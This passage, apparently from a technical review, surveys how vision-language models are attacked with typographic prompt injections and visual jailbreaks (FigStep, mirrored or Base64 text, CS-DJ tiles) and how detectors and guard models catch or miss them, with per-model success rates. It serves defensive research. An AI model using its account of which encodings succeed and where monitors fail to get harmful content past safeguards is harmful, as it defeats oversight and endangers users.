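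Such features seem to exist in newer encoders. The researchers found features in Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 that responded to signs, menus and product labels, and one in InternVL3.5 that responded to typewriter keys and engraved bottles. But these are selected examples, not detection rates. The researchers also applied their head-by-head trigger to InternVL3.5, with a threshold of 0.25 standard deviations, and report that about 1.8 of the 9 selected heads exceeded it per image. If head scores were normally distributed, about 3.6 heads would exceed that threshold on clean images, so the count is not evidence that the trigger detected text.

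## Can a monitor tell hostile text from harmless text?

Most text on streets and screens is harmless, so a detector can't identify an attack just by finding text. It would also have to determine what the text could make the model do and whether the user wants that.

### One picture, two correct verdicts

If a photograph shows a street sign that reads "No left turn", text-reading heads would attend to the sign, and other features might represent the metal plate and the road. None of them could show whether the city or a prankster put up the sign. A driving system may need the information in the text.

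A user asks an agent for the nightly rate of a deluxe room, and a banner in a screenshot of the hotel's website reads "Select your dates to see the nightly rate". The banner is an instruction that the agent should follow.

In a third image, an attacker has changed the banner to "Upgrade to the premium suite to continue", in the same place and typeface. An encoder feature could detect the new words. But if the user had asked for an upgrade, the agent would be right to follow the instruction.

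The third image is therefore hostile with one request and harmless with another. An encoder that receives only the image computes the same features both times, so any detector built on those features gives the same score. In a test made up of such pairs, recall would equal the false-positive rate at every threshold and the AUC would be 50%, no matter how many images the detector was trained on.

Many real attacks are easier to detect. A banner that asks for a password or tells the agent to ignore its instructions is suspicious with almost any user request, and a feature for such phrases might catch it. That feature would have to respond to what the words mean, not just to the presence of lettering. The word pairs that Wang and Ma (2025) built in *Textural or Textual* to study how encoders read could be used to test this. The pairs are synonyms, which look different but share a meaning, and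 paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning.

The style of inserted text is a poor guide to whether it is hostile. *QuISE* (2026) altered only the inserted text in 600 attacked images, each paired with a question. Some changes affected the text's look, such as its font, contrast or rotation, and others replaced or removed its meaning. Whether the text misled two open models depended mainly on its meaning. An attacker can therefore usually match the style of the surrounding page without weakening the attack.

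### A distance that predicts legibility

One proposed signal comes from comparing the image with the text it contains. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 jailbreak prompts as images of black text on a white background, at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They sent each image to four models with the message "Follow the instructions in the image". For the three commercial models, they switched off the provider's guardrails.

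They then used two separate embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, to measure how close each image I was to its own prompt p:

d(p, I) = ‖u_I − u_p‖,

where u_I and u_p are the two embeddings, scaled to length one. For such vectors, d² = 2 − 2 cos(u_I, u_p), so a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity. JinaCLIP's average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41. The table gives the share of successful attacks at five of the font sizes.

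| Font size | JinaCLIP distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 1.265 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 1.242 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 1.192 | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 1.115 | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 1.090 | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

The correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 for JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Each correlation is across twelve averages, one per font size, so it does not show how well distance predicts the outcome for a single image.

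Most of the relationship between embedding distance and attack success also comes from the two smallest fonts, 6 and 8 pixels. Without them, correlations calculated from the published averages range from −0.59 to +0.80, and those for GPT-4o and Claude are positive with both embedding models. Once the text is large enough to read, a smaller distance no longer reliably goes with a more successful attack.

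Balakrishnan and colleagues also altered the 20-pixel images, for example by rotating, blurring or inverting them. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99, and seven of the eight were statistically significant. Heavy blur raised the JinaCLIP distance from 1.110 to 1.244 and reduced the attack success rate on Claude from 18.0% to 0.7%. But the distance did not capture every difference between models. Moderate blur raised the distance to 1.162 but lowered the success rate on Mistral only from 74.5% to 73.5%. A 30-degree rotation raised the distance less, to 1.150, but cut the rate on Mistral to 37.7% and had no effect on GPT-4o.

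The researchers suggest that the distance could help detect attacks on agents in use. Their experiment can't support that, because every image was hostile, so they couldn't measure a false-positive rate. An image of a cake recipe in the same font would probably be about as close to its own text as an image of a jailbreak prompt is to its text. Calculating the distance also requires the text p, so a monitor would first have to read the words in the image, and could then examine them directly.

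Even among hostile prompts, the distance is a poor predictor of which ones are dangerous. Prompts from GPTFuzz, an automated attack generator, had the smallest average distance, 1.07, and never succeeded on GPT-4o when presented as images. Prompts from TAP, another generator, had an average distance of 1.12 and succeeded 38.4% of the time.

### Guards that receive the user's request

A fair test of intent needs harmless text that looks like the attack. Lee and Choi (2026) built such a test in *Beyond the Verdict* from 2,092 screenshots of real shopping, travel and entertainment websites. Language models wrote ordinary user requests for each page and three kinds of text to insert: a command that conflicts with the request, a command that fits it, and unrelated page copy. The benchmark has 9,954 request-screenshot pairs, 62% of which contain a conflicting command.

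For 6,168 of the attacks, they also made a harmless twin with the same page, request, position and style, but with an inserted command that fits the request. A guard that relied only on how the inserted text looks would flag the twins as often as the attacks.

Six general-purpose multimodal models were each instructed to act as a guard, compare the page with the request, and mark the text responsible for their verdict. A marked region counted as correct if its overlap with the true region was at least 30% of the area the two covered together. Llama-4-Scout, for example, caught 40.3% of the attacks and marked the right text in 11.7% of those, so it both caught and located 4.7% of all attacks.

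| Guard | Attacks caught | Caught and located | False alarms, ordinary harmless insertions | False alarms, harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 73.4% | 64.0% | 11.0% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2% | 45.3% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.1% | 42.6% | 17.9% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.1% | 20.1% | 17.6% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.4% | 1.8% | 47.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 40.3% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 18.6% |

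Gemma-3-27B flagged the twins almost as often as the attacks, so its recall of 63.4% is little evidence that it can tell them apart. The style of the inserted text explains only some of its errors, since about three quarters of its false alarms on harmless pages concerned ordinary page elements instead. When the other five models raised a false alarm, they usually quoted the inserted text but failed to check it properly against the request. This accounted for 97.4% of Qwen3-VL-32B's false alarms.

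All six guards flagged the twins more often than the ordinary harmless insertions, probably in part because every twin contains a command, whereas more than a third of the ordinary harmless insertions are page copy unrelated to the request.

Average precision, a standard detection score that summarises precision over all thresholds, would have hidden much of this. Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-VL-8B scored almost the same (75.1% and 75.2%), but Qwen3-VL-8B caught and located nine times as many attacks. Random guessing would score 62%, because 62% of the cases are attacks.

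Guards that received the user's request did not always use it. Lee and Choi took attacks that each guard had caught and replaced the user's request with one that endorsed the quoted command. GPT-5.6-luna then classified the command as harmless in 99.9% of cases, Qwen3-VL-32B in 58.7% and Llama-4-Scout in 29.9%.

They also tried splitting the decision into three steps.

1. The model scans the screenshot without the user's request and quotes any suspicious text.
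2. From the quote alone, it extracts the action that the text asks for.
3. It compares that action with the request, without the image.

With this procedure, Llama-4-Scout accepted 91.2% of endorsed commands. But false alarms on the twins rose for five of the six models, falling only for Gemma-4-31B (11.1%, down from 31.0%). Qwen3-VL-32B caught more attacks (70.1%, up from 48.2%) but also flagged more twins (33.1%, up from 19.8%). A twin's command is related to the request but not identical to it, so a strict comparison counts the difference as a conflict.

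In the first step, the model worked without the request and sometimes quoted text from the attack but nothing from the twin. For Gemma-4-31B, this happened with 27.1% of the attacks the procedure caught. This suggests that some injected commands stand out by their wording alone, even when position and style match. However, the model reading the text had a full language network, so the result does not show that encoder features contain the same information.

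The benchmark includes no encoder-based detectors and no models trained as guards, which might do better than general models following a prompt. Every screenshot contains inserted text, so the false-alarm rates may not apply to pages without it. People checked only a limited number of the labels.

### What the language model adds

A monitor inside the language model can detect how the content of a page relates to the user's request. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for text, using the attention from each token of a tool's response to each token of the request. This attention was weaker when the response contained a conflicting instruction than when it was harmless.

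A model with L layers and H attention heads per layer produces L × H attention values for each pair of tokens. The better of the two detectors passes each pair's values through a small network, averages the results and sorts the response into one of three classes: a conflicting instruction, a fitting instruction or no instruction. Separating the two harmless classes improved the detection of attacks, probably because fitting and conflicting instructions often use similar words.

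The detector wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless tool responses and missed at most 3% of attacks, averaged over eight kinds of application and three language models. An older method that looks for shifts in the model's activations wrongly flagged between 1% and 37%, depending on the application. GPT-4o wrote the test cases, and the training cases came from the same kinds of application, so the test cases were easier than unfamiliar attacks. On part of an outside benchmark, where user prompts conflicted with simple rules in the system prompt, the miss rate was 4% to 10%. Jia and colleagues leave multimodal agents to future work.

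A standard vision encoder cannot compute these features because it never receives the request. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) found in *Read or Ignore?* that retraining the encoder doesn't solve the problem. They added misleading words to photographs that already contained text, then asked two kinds of question about each scene. One required the model to identify an object and ignore the added words, and the other required it to read the original text. They then trained the vision encoder, the language model or both. The table gives accuracy on the images with misleading words.

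| Model | Part trained | Identifying objects | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 73.7% | 45.1% |
| | Vision encoder | 83.8% | 38.4% |
| | Language model | 97.8% | 50.0% |
| | Both | 97.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| | Vision encoder | 62.3% | 78.1% |
| | Language model | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| | Both | 98.5% | 85.3% |

In LLaVA, training the encoder made object recognition more robust but reading worse. In Qwen2.5-VL, it improved neither task. Training the language model improved both tasks in both models. However, the object questions in this table all used the same multiple-choice template, so the language model may have learned to ignore text whenever that template appeared, which is easier than interpreting each question. Waseda and colleagues measured the models' answers, not the detection of hostile text, but a monitor in the encoder would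 also lack access to the question.

### Where any added text is suspect

The argument that a monitor needs the request applies only when requests vary. If a system always performs the same task, whether an image is hostile depends on the image alone. A model that classifies photographs of skin lesions, for example, has no reason to follow writing in the picture. Hufe and colleagues recommend their text-blind versions of CLIP for such uses, where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. An alarm that detects text would be a milder measure, since it could send the image to a person without changing the model.

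Flagging every image that contains text works only if harmless text is rare or quick to review. Suppose that 2% of a clinic's photographs include a ruler with numbers or a printed label, and that one in 10,000 carries an attack. A perfect text detector would flag 201 of 10,000 images to catch one attack, so its precision would be 0.5%. A clinic might accept that, because someone would have to review only 2% of the images. The same detector would be impractical for a web agent, because nearly every screenshot contains text.

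The household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu tested only had to find and move objects, but even in this seemingly narrow task, an alarm that flags any text would go off constantly, because real kitchens are full of printed packaging. The attacker's sticker carried the name of the object the robot was looking for, so a better alarm might flag that name only when it is on something that looks like a different object.

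Besides CLIP, the robot used an object detector called DETIC, which Iranmanesh and Liu describe as unaffected by written words. CLIP's label replaced DETIC's whenever CLIP's similarity score was high enough. The robot could have run a check when the two labels differed for an area containing the target's name, although the researchers did not test this. The check would need to happen early, because the wrong label stayed in the robot's map after the sticker had left its view.

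### Photographs of real writing

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the most varied collection of real typographic attacks. It contains 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, covering 660 objects and 206 words. Nine people took the photographs with different phones. Each photograph has a clean version, with the writing painted over in the colour of the note, and a synthetic version, with the same word added digitally.

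Each encoder had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 encoders, average accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the handwriting than on the clean images, and 36 points lower with the digital text. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. They are probably also easier to detect, which would help an alarm catch the most harmful cases.

Westerhoff and colleagues also found that a larger language model can partly make up for a vulnerable encoder. The LLaVA models they tested all use the same OpenAI encoder, which on its own was correct on 33.85% of the handwritten attacks. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA was correct on 58.43% and the 34-billion-parameter version on 84.85%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain much of the information about the object, even when the encoder's classification follows the word.

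The closest thing to a detection test on real handwriting measured classification accuracy, not detection rates. In this test, Liu and colleagues suppressed a text head only when it was unusually active. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of objects with handwritten labels, this raised average accuracy over five CLIP models from 45.6% to 76.8%, compared with 82.4% when the heads were always off. On PAINT, another set of objects with sticky notes, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.4%, compared with 70.9% when the heads were always off.

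The method changes nothing unless at least one head exceeds its threshold, so it must have triggered on an average of at least 31% of Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. The true share is probably much higher, because the method kept about 85% of the improvement on both sets. Liu and colleagues write that clean images rarely trigger the method, but they don't report a false-positive rate.

SCAM's matched versions would allow a cleaner test of a text alarm. The clean photographs still show the sticky note, so an alarm that only responds to coloured squares of paper would fail. Developers could also set the alarm on the digital text and test it on the handwriting, to check whether it had learned particular typefaces. But SCAM has no photographs with harmless notes, such as a clock labelled "clock" or a reminder to change its battery, so a perfect score would show only that the alarm can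 find writing.

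## Can the encoder recognise a visual jailbreak, or does that take the language model?

Suppose a user wants instructions for hacking into personal devices but expects the model to refuse. The user can instead write "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" and attach a hacking-related picture. Neither the sentence nor the picture is harmful by itself. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and calls such requests implicitly harmful.

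As with injected text, the encoder's features do not depend on the prompt. This is a bigger problem for jailbreaks because the attacker usually writes the prompt too, and can move the harmful part there if a monitor checks only the image.

In the extreme case, the image is blank and an encoder monitor has nothing to detect. Wei and colleagues report that attaching a blank image to openly harmful requests raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by about 28 points.

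### What makes a jailbreak image work?

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the image's contribution from the prompt's. They tested five multimodal models on 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT collection. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests when they had no image, none when they were paired with an unrelated harmless picture, and 28.4% when they were paired with images from the CS-DJ attack.

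The table gives the success rates of five ways to build the image. An automated judge scored the answers.

| Attack | What the image contains | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | The request as plain text | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| MML, mirrored | The request in mirror writing | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
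| MML, Base64 | The request in a simple letter code | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| CS-DJ | Parts of the request among distracting pictures | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| VisCo | A generated scene that supports an invented context | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

The same kind of image can jailbreak one model and fail almost completely on another. So an encoder monitor might recognise a jailbreak attempt, but it can't predict from the image alone whether the attempt will succeed.

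The most informative experiment used the CS-DJ attack, whose images have twelve tiles. Three contain parts of the request and nine are distractors. Chen and colleagues filled the distractor tiles with AI-generated scenes that matched the request, then swapped the scenes between requests. The swap left the number of tiles, the file size and the pixel statistics almost unchanged, but it lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 points. A monitor that scored the scenes without the request would produce the same set of scores before and after the swap, even though the attack had weakened.

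This effect is real but limited. It fell to 8.9 points when scenes were swapped only within the same category of harm, and none of the other four models showed a reliable effect. The rates also depend on the automated judge, typically differing by about 10 points between judges. Even with random noise in the nine distractor tiles, the attack succeeded 19% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, so much of its success probably comes from the tiles with text, which an encoder might detect.

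Simple image statistics won't identify the attack, since neither pixel entropy nor JPEG file size reliably separated attack tiles from harmless photographs. Raising the number of different distractors from one to nine had no detectable effect on the attack's success. But on Gemma-3-4B, a version with wide white borders succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 41% for a version with less white space. A monitor trained on one version could learn to detect the borders and miss the same attack in another layout.

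### Comparing image and prompt through CLIP

A detector can use the prompt without running the protected language model. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, which embeds the image and the prompt separately. Its detector works in five steps.

1. GPT-4o turns written content policies into short concepts for each kind of harm, such as "Biometric leaks" and "Phishing attempts" for privacy. CLIP embeds the concepts, which form a memory P.
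2. The detector compares the embedding E of the image, and then that of the prompt, with every concept: Z = softmax(E·Pᵀ/√d), where d is the length of the embedding. The softmax turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, receives both lists of shares together. Nian and colleagues train it only on safe inputs.
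4. The detector raises an alarm if the rebuilt lists differ too much from the originals.
5. If an input resembles none of the stored concepts, the detector replaces the least-used concept with one derived from that input.

The autoencoder can flag an unusual combination of topics, such as a picture of a weapon with a prompt about assembly. But its only input is how close the picture and the prompt are to each harmful topic, so it has no representation of what the user is asking the model to do with the picture.

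JailDAM detects some types of jailbreak much better than others. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, tested it on attacks that had succeeded against LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with false positives limited to 5%. It caught 92.6% of FigStep images and 91.3% of a mixed collection called JailBreakV, but only 34.2% of images from JAMLLM, an attack that optimises pixels and produces noise unlike anything on JailDAM's list of harmful topics.

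CIDER, an older detector that compares image and text embeddings, had the opposite problem in the same test, catching 76.6% of the optimised images but 42.6% of JailBreakV and 1% of FigStep. It was built for optimised images, and *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) leaves other jailbreaks to future work. The paper also acknowledges that CIDER makes the protected model less useful on normal tasks.

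CIDER's results on optimised images vary a lot between tests. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two such attacks, VAJM and UMK. On LLaVA, its AUCs were 34.89% and 32.58%, which means that attacked inputs usually got lower scores than safe ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, they were 84.41% and 50.16%. Comparing embeddings, as CIDER does, evidently doesn't work reliably across models and attacks.

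### Early monitors in the language model

The language model's attention layers combine the image and the prompt. The last input token is a convenient place for a monitor to read the result, because in these models it can carry information from all the earlier tokens. The monitor can read it before the model writes its first word.

NEARSIDE, from 2024, uses a single direction in these activations. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, built pairs of inputs, one with an optimised jailbreak image and one with a clean image. They took the last token's vector from the last layer and averaged the differences:

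D = (1/n) Σᵢ (Eᵢ,attacked − Eᵢ,clean).

The detector measures how far a new input's vector extends along D. The threshold is the average of this measurement over all training inputs, attacked and clean. If there are equal numbers of each, and clean inputs average 1 and attacked ones average 5, the threshold is 3.

NEARSIDE classified 83.1% of inputs correctly on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, and took 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the attacked image produced a harmful answer and the clean one did not, so the test excluded failed attacks, which a monitor would also encounter in use.

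PIP, the attention-based detector from the SAEgis comparison, also dates from 2024. It runs the model on a question unrelated to the user's prompt, so it loses the main advantage of reading the language model, which is that the model processes the image and the user's request together.

HiddenDetect looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collected words that models use in refusals, such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", and made a vector r with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. At each layer l, the detector converts the last token's activation into scores for all words, hₗ, and calculates

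Fₗ = cos(hₗ, r).

The overall score is the area under the curve of F across the range of layers in which harmful examples raise F more than they do in the final layer. If F is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 at three neighbouring layers, the area is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45.

On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUC was 99.7% for harmful requests with related images and 84.6% for FigStep images. The refusal signal appeared in later layers when the input included an image, and jailbreaks succeeded more often when the signal peaked late.

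Despite a decent AUC, HiddenDetect missed every FigStep image when Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, set its threshold to allow at most 0.1% false positives on validation data. It also has trouble with text that the model must first decode, as in MML. Liang and colleagues measured its AUC on MML as 45.27% with LLaVA and 33.69% with Qwen2.5-VL, but 91.32% with CogVLM.

Liang and colleagues replaced the refusal words with a linear probe at each layer, trained on 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful inputs, without any jailbreaks. On average, jailbreaks scored between the safe and harmful inputs, as if the attack had hidden only part of the harm. An autoencoder trained on the safe inputs' scores used this pattern to detect jailbreaks, with AUCs of at least 99.97% on five attacks and three models. Results this close to perfect can also mean that the safe and attacked inputs differed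 in ways unrelated to harm.

### Recognised but not refused

A successful jailbreak prevents refusal, so a monitor that looks for refusal can miss it. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that evidence of harm remains even then. In the middle and late layers, linear probes almost perfectly separated harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused and harmful inputs that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings.

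Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harmful intent but fails to refuse. They measure how much the image contributes to that failure. If h(I, T) is the last token's activation for image I and text T, and h(T) is the activation for the text alone, the shift is

s = [h(I, T) − h(T)]·d,

where d is a vector of length one that points from the average refused input to the average successful jailbreak. Dividing s by the length of the whole change gives a value between −1 and 1. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this was usually above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

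The shift also depends on the pairing of image and request. The HADES collection has five generated images for each harmful request. Wei and colleagues ranked these by CLIP similarity to the request and found that more similar images produced larger shifts and more successful jailbreaks. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' swapping experiment, although CLIP similarity may also reflect how clearly an image depicts something harmful.

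Projecting activations onto d separated successful jailbreaks from refused requests with an AUC above 85% in the middle and late layers. Wei and colleagues mainly used the shift to prevent jailbreaks, subtracting it from the activation whenever the normalised value exceeded 0.2. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the success rate of HADES requests with generated images from 77.3% to 12.2%, while the score on a test of ordinary visual tasks fell only from 32.1 to 31.6. Adding the direction to the activations of refused requests turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks, which is evidence that the direction helps cause jailbreaks.

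### Unfamiliar is not the same as malicious

JailDAM learns what safe inputs look like and flags everything else. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, tested it with harmless inputs of a new kind included, such as questions about medical images. Recall fell only from 97.62% to 94.52%, but precision fell from 94.91% to 56.92% and AUC from 91.26% to 70.57%. The distance scores had failed in much the same way when they flagged clean satellite images.

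Their alternative, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), compares a new input with known attacks as well as known harmless inputs. It first needs a layer where the two are far apart. Hua and colleagues looked for one using pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but differ in intent, such as one about sniping bargains on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. They scored each layer in three ways:

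- the width of the gap that a linear classifier can leave between the two classes
- how tightly each class clusters
- the distance between the two class averages, relative to the spread within each class

The middle layers did best, including layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA-v1.6-7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A small network then compresses the last token's activation, which can have 4,096 values, to 256 values. Its training loss has two terms, L = αL_dataset + βL_separation, with β five times as large as α. The first term pulls together examples from the same dataset and pushes apart those from different datasets. The second term pushes the average of the harmless examples away from the average of the malicious ones.

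RCS has two versions. The first, called KCD, uses nearest neighbours:

s(x) = ‖z − b₍ₖ₎‖ − ‖z − m₍ₖ₎‖,

where z is the compressed vector scaled to length one, b₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest harmless example and m₍ₖ₎ its k-th nearest malicious one, with k = 50. Suppose an attack is 0.9 from its 50th harmless neighbour and 0.4 from its 50th malicious one. Its score is 0.5. An unfamiliar X-ray might be 1.1 from the harmless examples and 1.3 from the malicious ones, for a score of −0.2. A detector that measured only the distance to harmless examples would find the X-ray more suspicious than the attack.

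The second version, MCD, models each training dataset as a Gaussian distribution. An input's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless dataset's distribution minus its distance to the nearest malicious one.

Hua and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples and tested on equal numbers of harmless and malicious inputs, some with images and some without. They used two families of JailBreakV attacks for training and a third for testing. The table gives results for detectors that protect LLaVA. The KCD and MCD results are averages over 20 runs.

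| Detector | What it reads | Recall | False positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | FLAVA, a general image-text encoder | 37.6% | 18.0% | 61.7% |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 70.6% | 27.1% | 78.9% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for attacks | CLIP | 93.4% | 24.4% | 91.5% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA, layers 16–29 | 79.9% | 16.8% | 90.1% |
| KCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 94.1% | 10.1% | 97.7% |
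| MCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 97.2% | 15.2% | 98.6% |

Adding examples of attacks raised JailDAM's AUC by 12.6 points without any access to LLaVA (third row), and switching from that version to MCD added another 7.1. Much of the improvement therefore came from the attack examples, so Hua and colleagues' claim that the weak FLAVA results prove a detector must read the protected model looks too strong.

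The false-positive rates are still far too high for a busy service. Even KCD would stop about one harmless input in ten, and its rate varied considerably between runs. Hua and colleagues suggest choosing a stricter threshold, but they don't report the recall it would give. RCS also failed on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, but adding five to ten examples to its training data greatly improved its results.

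### A few neurons from many layers

Gan and colleagues doubt that any single layer is enough. They trained a linear classifier for each layer, using one kind of attack and one set of harmless inputs. Nearly all the classifiers were close to 100% accurate on similar data. But on new attacks and new harmless inputs, every classifier for the model Janus-Pro fell below 80% accuracy on at least one test set.

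Their detector uses only the individual values in a layer, or neurons, that a jailbreak seems to need. For a jailbreak x that works, they learn a mask m with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The mask weakens the layer's output o to (1 − m) ⊙ o, where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors value by value. Training minimises

λ Σⱼ mⱼ + loss(output, refusal),

so it looks for the fewest neurons whose suppression turns "Sure" into "Sorry". A neuron counts as a jailbreak neuron if its mask value exceeds a threshold of 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model. The detector collects these neurons from every third or fifth layer and passes their activations to a linear classifier.

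When trained on JailBreakV and limited to at most 5% false positives, the detector caught 94.2% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA, which it had not trained on. It also caught every FigStep image, but JailBreakV contains images of that type. In a stricter test of generalisation, the version trained only on FigStep caught 73.2% of JailBreakV and 52.4% of JAMLLM. The variety of attacks in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the choice of neurons.

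### SALLIE

SALLIE also combines many layers, but without learning a mask or a projection. For each layer, Azov and colleagues store the last token's activation for about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. These include text and images, jailbreaks and prompt injections. For a new input, SALLIE finds the k most similar stored examples at each layer l, calculates the share that are malicious, and averages the shares over a range of layers R:

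p(x) = (1/|R|) Σₗ [ (number of malicious neighbours at layer l)/k ].

If k = 11 and three layers have 11, 9 and 7 malicious neighbours, the score is 27/33, or about 0.82. SALLIE can use principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors before the search.

Azov and colleagues compared three ways to choose the settings. With shared settings, every model used the same k, vector length, relative range of layers and threshold. With threshold-only calibration, they adjusted only the threshold for each model. With full calibration, they chose every setting separately for each model. In all three cases, they minimised missed attacks on validation data while limiting false positives to 0.1%.

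The visual test had 646 attacks and 460 harmless inputs. Of the attacks, 200 were FigStep jailbreaks and 446 were prompt injections.

| Model | F1, shared settings | F1, threshold only | Caught / false alarms, threshold only | F1, full calibration | Caught / false alarms, full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 50% | 99% | 630 / 0 | 96% | 646 / 49 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68% | 98% | 623 / 3 | – | – |
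| Gemma-3-4B | 71% | 71% | 352 / 0 | 83% | 457 / 0 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 43% | 37% | 147 / 1 | 44% | 182 / 0 |

The shared threshold for images was 0.90, so the example above would have passed. On Phi-3.5 the calibrated threshold was 0.682, and the detector would have flagged the same score. Changing only the threshold nearly doubled the F1 score.

Gemma-4 is a stronger test of the method because Azov and colleagues had not used it to choose the other settings. Adjusting only the threshold raised SALLIE's F1 on Gemma-4 from 68% to 98%. The detector itself did not transfer, because SALLIE still had to run all the stored examples through Gemma-4 to build a new reference set. A new threshold didn't help on Gemma-3 or SmolVLM2.

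More calibration can also increase false positives. On Phi-3.5, full calibration lowered the threshold to 0.06. That threshold worked on the validation data but flagged 49 harmless test inputs, a false-positive rate of 10.7% instead of 0.1%. It flagged 37% of the inputs from LLaVA-Bench, a small set.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, used as a judge with written instructions and no examples, had a visual F1 of 54%, compared with SALLIE's 99%. Neither system raised false alarms, so the difference comes from missed attacks. Based on its published miss rates, Gemini caught about 236 of the 646 attacks, while SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught 630. GPT-4.1-Mini did better than Gemini, with an F1 of 85%. Both judges are small models from 2025, and neither had SALLIE's 65,000 labelled examples, so these results are weak evidence of how a current or specially trained judge would compare.

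Azov and colleagues also ran KCD on the same data, choosing its threshold by the same rule. With Phi-3.5, its average F1 on images was 97%, with 9% false positives. With Gemma-3, its average F1 on images was 83%, the same as fully calibrated SALLIE's, but it wrongly flagged 34% of harmless images, while SALLIE flagged none. KCD's overall F1 on Gemma-3, with text included, ranged from 65% to 89% depending on the random start of training. SALLIE doesn't have this variation because it doesn't train a network.

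### Are the harmless images too easy?

The 460 harmless inputs come from visual question-answering sets, which pair pictures with ordinary questions. The attacks look quite different. FigStep images are lists of text, and the injections are either web-agent attacks or instructions typeset on a plain background. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the kind of input without recognising harm.

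The text sent with an image can partly reveal an attack. EEG-Defender, a detector that reads only this text, caught all the FigStep attacks and 91% of the injections. For some injections, the text included descriptions of an agent's tools, which an ordinary question about a picture would presumably lack. EEG-Defender also flagged 53% of the harmless inputs, so the text alone is not enough to separate them from attacks reliably. Its visual F1 was 81%, only seven points above what a detector that flagged everything would score.

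Fully calibrated SALLIE caught all 140 typeset injections on Phi-3.5 but missed all of them on Gemma-3. When Azov and colleagues averaged Gemma-3's activations over all input positions instead of using only the last one, SALLIE missed 24%. Gemma-3's activations therefore contained information about the injections that SALLIE could not detect from the last position at those settings.

Hua and colleagues found a clearer sign of an easy test in the data that Nian and colleagues used for JailDAM. Using LLaVA's activations, they measured only each input's Mahalanobis distance from 414 harmless inputs, with no attacks in the training data and no learned projection. This separated malicious from harmless inputs with an AUC of 99.36%. Distance from familiar inputs is a poor sign of harm, so the two collections must differ in some more obvious way.

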